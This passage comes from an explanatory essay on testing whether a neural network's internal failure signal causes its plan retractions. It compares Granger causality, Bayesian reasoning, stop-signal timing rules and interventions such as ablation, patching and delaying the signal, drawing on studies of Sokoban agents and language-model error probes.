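The signal may have triggered the retraction. Contact with the wall then produces the signal in two ticks, and the signal needs two more to bring down the plan:

$$\text{contact} \rightarrow \text{failure signal} \rightarrow \text{retraction}$$

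Contact may instead be a *common cause*, an earlier process that produces both the signal and the retraction:

$$\text{failure signal} \leftarrow \text{contact} \rightarrow \text{retraction}$$

Here a hidden cause produces the failure signal after two ticks, and it produces the retraction after four by a separate, slower route. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which a hidden cause affects one series after two steps and another after four.

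Finally, the signal and the retraction may be unrelated. Perhaps the probe responds at about tick 6 of every level, and the plan lost to a stronger rival at tick 8:

$$\text{time in the level} \rightarrow \text{early signal} \qquad\qquad \text{stronger rival} \rightarrow \text{retraction}$$

Shuffling the events between levels can show that the signal is unrelated to the retraction, but it can't reveal a common cause, which would also make the two vary together across events.

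The network may still have detected the failure even if a common cause produced both the measured signal and the retraction. If that cause is activity that registers contact with the wall, that activity is the real failure signal and the researcher has measured a by-product. But if the cause is the difficulty of the question, the network may not have detected anything. A hard question could lower a language model's score on a correctness probe from the first words and also make the model change its answer more often later.

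But difficulty can't fully explain such a probe's scores. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested the probe on 73 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, so difficulty was the same within each pair. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 percent of the pairs.

### What Granger causality adds

Researchers who can't intervene often test for *Granger causality*, which Clive Granger introduced in 1969. One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other signal beyond what the other signal's own past already allows. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, defines this by the variance of the prediction errors. For a failure signal and a plan, the condition is

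$$\operatorname{var}(\text{error with the signal's past}) < \operatorname{var}(\text{error without it})$$

where both predictions also use the plan's own past, along with that of any other recorded signals. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two variances gives the strength of the link. If the variance is 0.04 without the signal and 0.01 with it, the strength is ln 4, or about 1.39. A strength of zero means that the signal doesn't help.

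Controlling for the plan's past strength removes one kind of false positive. Suppose a plan's strength falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5, and the researcher counts a retraction once it drops below 0.4. A failure probe that partly reads this weakening could easily respond before the retraction and give a positive lead time. But the plan's past values already predict a next value of about 0.3. The probe adds nothing to that prediction, so the test finds no Granger causality.

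The test fails when a hidden common cause produces both the failure signal and the collapse of the plan. In the example with contact at tick 4, the plan is still at full strength at tick 6, so its own past doesn't predict the collapse. The failure signal has already begun, which shows that contact has occurred. A researcher who sees the signal can therefore predict the collapse at tick 8 much better than one who sees only the plan, even though removing the signal would not prevent the collapse. Including contact in both predictions would eliminate this advantage, but the researcher would have to know about the common cause and measure it.

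Elvira gives the example of a simplified model of the body in which breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If researchers record only heart rate and blood pressure, they may find a Granger link between them, even though changing heart rate in this model would not change blood pressure. A hidden intermediate step is less serious. If a failure signal affects the plan only through unrecorded activity, the test will wrongly show a direct link, but the signal still influences the plan.

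Recording everything, which is possible in a network but not in a body, doesn't make the test reliable. If the network computes without randomness, its complete state at one tick and the input determine the plan at the next. The plan can therefore be predicted perfectly from them, and leaving out the failure signal makes the prediction worse only if no other activity carries the same information. Networks often hold several copies of the same information, so a signal that really triggers the retraction could still fail the test.

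Noise and infrequent recording can also hide real links. Elvira simulated a chain of five processes, each driving the next, for 500 time steps. The standard test found every link when there was no measurement noise, but only 38 percent of them at the highest noise level. Infrequent recording can also change which links appear. Suppose contact affects the failure signal one tick later, the signal affects the plan one tick after that, and none of the three depends on its own past values. If the researcher records every second tick, contact will predict the plan and the failure signal will predict nothing.

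Repeating the test over many levels doesn't rule out a common cause, which may work the same way in all of them. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that, in time series generally, a hidden cause can create a predictive link that is stable across environments. The method it proposes relies on the differences that interventions produce, though its mathematical guarantee covers only linear systems with stable hidden causes.

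### An early error signal that didn't help to correct errors

Yuan and colleagues did intervene. They trained a probe to detect wrong final answers on 100 mathematics problems and tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored an AUROC of 0.95 when it read the end of the complete solution.

It scored 0.79 from the first step alone, while a classifier that read the text of that step scored 0.59. The model's stated confidence differed only slightly between wrong and correct solutions, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 on a scale from 1 to 5.

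The gap between the probe and the text may be smaller than these figures suggest. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first-step probe runs from 0.63 to 0.84, and the text classifier relied on word frequencies. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

At the first step, this signal is a forecast of failure. When Yuan and colleagues had four models attempt 50 problems five times each, the wrong attempts at a problem scored higher on average than the correct ones, so the signal reflects more than the problem's difficulty, although the difference was very small in Qwen2.5-14B. What the signal reflects may also change as the solution develops. In Qwen2.5-3B, it separated wrong solutions from correct ones most clearly at the first step, while in Qwen2.5-7B the gap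 in average scores grew from 0.11 to 0.38. Some of that growth could be a response to errors the model had already made, but testing this would require marking where each error occurred.

The researchers then tried four ways of using the signal to get more correct answers: steering, selection, retrying and patching. The table also lists a variant of patching in which they subtracted only the error direction.

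| What they did | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted the error direction while the model wrote | From 53 to between 47 and 56 percent | From 60 to between 60 and 64 percent |
| Selected the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62 percent (56 at random, 75 by majority vote) | 70 percent (72 at random, 75 by majority vote) |
| Asked the model to revise every solution | From 60 to 57 percent | From 70 to 67 percent |
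| Replaced activations with those from a correct solution | From 65 to 35 percent | No change from 33 percent |
| Blended the two in equal parts | From 65 to 0 percent | From 33 to 7 percent |
| Subtracted the error direction on the problems used for patching | From 65 to between 61 and 65 percent | From 33 to 47 percent |

Even when the researchers requested revisions only for solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one point in each model. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can indicate an error but can't correct it.

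The experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. Selection and retrying don't change the signal inside the model, so they can't show whether it has a causal role. Their failure suggests that the probe is poor at choosing between finished solutions and that the model is poor at revising them.

Patching changes the activations, but the damage it caused is weak evidence that the error signal matters. A hidden state contains much more than an error signal, including information about what the model has just written, so mixing in part of a state from another solution could ruin the output even if the error signal doesn't matter. The results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest this happened, because blending the two states equally did more harm than complete replacement. If the harm came from altering the error signal, complete replacement should have done at least as much.

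Subtracting only the error direction is a fairer test. On the problems used for patching, which each model had solved in some attempts but not others, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 14 points. If that effect is real, the direction has a causal role. However, the percentages for this model in the patching experiment all fit a test on just 15 problems. If so, the number of correct answers rose from five to seven, which could easily be chance.

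A more basic problem for the timing test is that Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy, not retractions. If a failure signal triggers retractions, removing it should make the model keep more of its failed plans, so accuracy should fall or stay the same. The lack of improvement in accuracy is therefore compatible with a signal that triggers every retraction.

Retractions can also change a lot with little change in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues steered three models along their confidence direction, starting after an answer the model would normally have checked. Raising confidence led the models to propose about four fewer answers and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. Lowering it led them to propose nearly five more answers and write about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the direction's effect.

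Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar contrast in a transformer with 3 million parameters, which is small enough to examine closely. They trained it on a number puzzle in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each calculation and the numbers that remain, and writes BACK when it returns to an earlier state. A program can check whether the target is still reachable from a given state, so the researchers knew which states were dead ends.

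Probes could read from the activations whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be correct. Steering with such directions produced no consistent improvement. In the comparisons that varied the number of steered attention heads (small components within a layer), the best setting corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong. Steering did change how often the model wrote BACK, increasing it in some problems and decreasing it in others, so the researchers point out that the directions had some causal effect. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how much of this change any disturbance would produce.

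Not all of this model's BACKs are responses to dead ends. Nwadike and colleagues generated the training examples with a version of A*, which abandons a branch when another looks better. In one example, the target is 515 and the numbers are 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 and 75. The search begins with 7 × 75 = 525 and immediately goes back, although the solution it eventually finds is 525 − 8 − 2. A model that learned from such examples also learned to retract plans that work. A causal test would have to separate those retractions from the ones made at dead ends, which the reachability labels make possible.

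### What one observation is worth

An intervention can reveal much more than the order of the failure signal and the retraction, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that the signal triggers retractions and that a common cause produces both. If the signal is the trigger, the researcher expects it to come first in 90 percent of measured retractions rather than all of them, because some probe readings may be late and some retractions may have other causes. If a common cause produces both with variable delays, the researcher expects the signal to come first in 70 percent.

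The researcher then examines one retraction and finds that the signal came first. The probability that the signal is the trigger becomes

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.70} \approx 0.56$$

This is only slightly more than the researcher's initial 50 percent. The reverse order would have been more informative. It has a probability of 10 percent under one explanation and 30 percent under the other, so it would have lowered the probability of the former to 25 percent.

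Now suppose that the researcher removes the signal and the plan survives. The researcher had expected this in 85 percent of cases if the signal is the trigger, but in only 10 percent under a common cause, where it would happen mainly because the removal disturbed something else. Starting again from even odds, the probability is

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.10} \approx 0.89$$

With these figures, it would take nine retractions in a row in the expected order to provide as much evidence as that one result.

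Even hundreds of retractions might not be enough to distinguish the explanations, because the 70 percent is a guess, and a common cause with steady delays could put the signal first every time. More retractions would give a more precise estimate of how often the signal leads, but would help little if both explanations can produce the same rate. The figures for the ablation are guesses too, but the researcher can check the 10 percent by removing random activity of the same size and counting how often the plan survives.

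### Early enough to have stopped the action

Research on how the brain cancels movements uses a stricter timing rule. In a *stop-signal task*, a target appears and the participant prepares to respond. On some trials a stop signal follows, and the participant has to cancel the response.

Hanes, Patterson and Schall (1998) applied the rule to single neurons in monkeys doing such a task. The neurons were in the frontal eye field, a brain region that helps to control eye movements. To have a role in controlling the movement, a neuron had to fire differently when the monkey cancelled the movement than when the monkey made it, and this difference had to begin before the monkey's stopping process finished.

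Nobody can observe the end of that process, because a successful stop produces no movement. Researchers estimate it by treating the task as a race between going and stopping. Suppose the stop signal comes 150 milliseconds after the target, and the monkey moves anyway on 40 percent of those trials. These are presumably the trials on which it was going to move earliest. If the earliest 40 percent of its ordinary movements begin within 250 milliseconds of the target, stopping takes about 100 milliseconds. A neuron whose activity first differs 120 milliseconds after the stop signal responds too late to have cancelled the movement.

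In the frontal eye field, neurons whose activity built up before a movement met this standard, while those that responded only to the target did not. Later recordings from the supplementary eye field, another region involved in eye movements, showed neurons whose activity correlated with response times but did not control when the movement began.

Applied to a network, the rule requires more than a positive lead time. The researcher first measures how long a failure signal needs to take effect by inserting one, at its natural strength, and timing the collapse of the plan. If this takes *D* ticks, a natural signal can have triggered a retraction only if

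$$\text{lead time} \geq D$$

If an inserted signal takes four ticks to bring down the plan (*D* = 4), a natural signal with a lead time of +2 probably came too late to cause the retraction, even though it came first. In the Sokoban network, the distance between the dead end and the junction sets a minimum for *D*. The researcher should measure *D* in several levels, since a weakly supported plan may collapse sooner.

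If inserting the signal never makes the network retract the plan, *D* doesn't exist, and no lead time would be long enough to support a causal role for that signal. Even if *D* exists, a common cause may have produced a particular retraction, because the by-products of that cause can also appear early enough.

### Changing the signal itself

Four interventions complete the test. Suppose that in an unaltered run the plan enters a blocked corridor, the failure signal begins at tick 5 and the network retracts the plan at tick 8. The explanations predict the following results:

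| Intervention | The signal triggers the retraction | A common cause produces both | The signal is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the signal | The plan survives or collapses later | Retraction at tick 8 | Retraction at tick 8 |
| Insert the signal in a level with no dead end | The plan collapses about three ticks later | The plan survives | The plan survives |
| Delay the signal by four ticks | Retraction at tick 12 | Retraction at tick 8 | Retraction at tick 8 |
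| Open the dead end | No signal and no retraction | No signal and no retraction | The signal remains but the retraction may disappear |

Removing the failure signal by setting its activity to zero can put the network in a state it never normally enters. It is safer to replace the activity with what the network produces at the same place and tick in a matched level where the corridor is open. The researcher should change as little else as possible and check that the network still plans normally elsewhere on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on cases from 512 levels, but they reversed the negative activity beside the path instead of removing it.

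If the retraction still happens at tick 8 after the researcher removes the signal, the signal may have had no role, or the network may have kept another copy of it. Rodrigues and Kang's experiment had this limitation when they removed the readable information about Sudoku violations. Training a new probe on the altered activations can reveal a remaining copy. The researcher can then remove that copy and repeat the test until no probe can find the signal or the retraction changes.

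The failure signal can be inserted by activation patching, which here means copying activity from a blocked corridor into an open one. The copied activity should be no stronger than usual, because a large enough disturbance might destroy any plan. Copying activity of the same size from an unrelated part of the board is a useful control. The result is more convincing if the network drops only the plan that uses the corridor and keeps its plans for the other boxes.

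The copied activity must also not encode the wall itself, because that could cause a retraction even if the failure signal has no effect. A second control would detect this by copying the activity around the wall from a run where no plan enters the corridor.

**Delaying the signal.** From tick 5 onwards, the researcher replaces the signal at each tick with its value from four ticks earlier, so it begins at tick 9. If a common cause produces both the signal and the retraction, the network still retracts the plan at tick 8, and the lead time changes from +3 to −1. If the signal triggers the retraction, the retraction moves to tick 12 and the lead time stays at +3.

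This is probably the most informative of the four interventions. General damage to the network could prevent a retraction or bring one about, but it is unlikely to postpone one by exactly the length of the delay. Trying several delays makes a coincidence even less likely and can also reveal a backup. In this example, a slower process would bring down the plan at tick 11 if the signal hadn't already done so:

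| Delay | Retraction if the signal is the only trigger | Retraction under a common cause | Retraction if there is also a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tick 8 | Tick 8 | Tick 8 |
| 2 ticks | Tick 10 | Tick 8 | Tick 10 |
| 4 ticks | Tick 12 | Tick 8 | Tick 11 |
| 6 ticks | Tick 14 | Tick 8 | Tick 11 |

If the network has a backup, removing the signal completely would also delay the retraction to tick 11, not prevent it. A researcher who recorded only whether the network retracted the plan would conclude that the signal had no effect.

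Delaying the failure signal to see whether the retraction also comes later works only if the researcher can delay the signal without delaying the plan itself. In the Sokoban network, both are values in the same channel, so delaying the whole channel would delay the plan too. The researcher would have to delay only the values at the end of the corridor and measure when the network retracts the plan at the junction.

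In a language model, the signal may have to pass through the written text to reach the plan. Delaying an internal signal by four tokens can change the words the model writes in between, and the altered run may have no retraction comparable to the original one. Delaying the signal within a single token, from one layer to a later one, would avoid this but leave a much smaller range in which to measure a shift.

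The researcher opens the dead end by removing the wall at the end of the corridor and leaves the rest of the level unchanged. If the measured activity is still there, it doesn't depend on the plan failing, and the researcher can reject it as a failure signal. If both the activity and the retraction disappear, the activity may have triggered the retraction, or both may have had a common cause that opening the corridor also removed.

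The network may also drop the plan in the open corridor at about the same tick as before. If so, the dead end probably did not cause the original retraction, and the researcher should exclude that retraction's lead time from the test for detection, however early the failure signal appeared.
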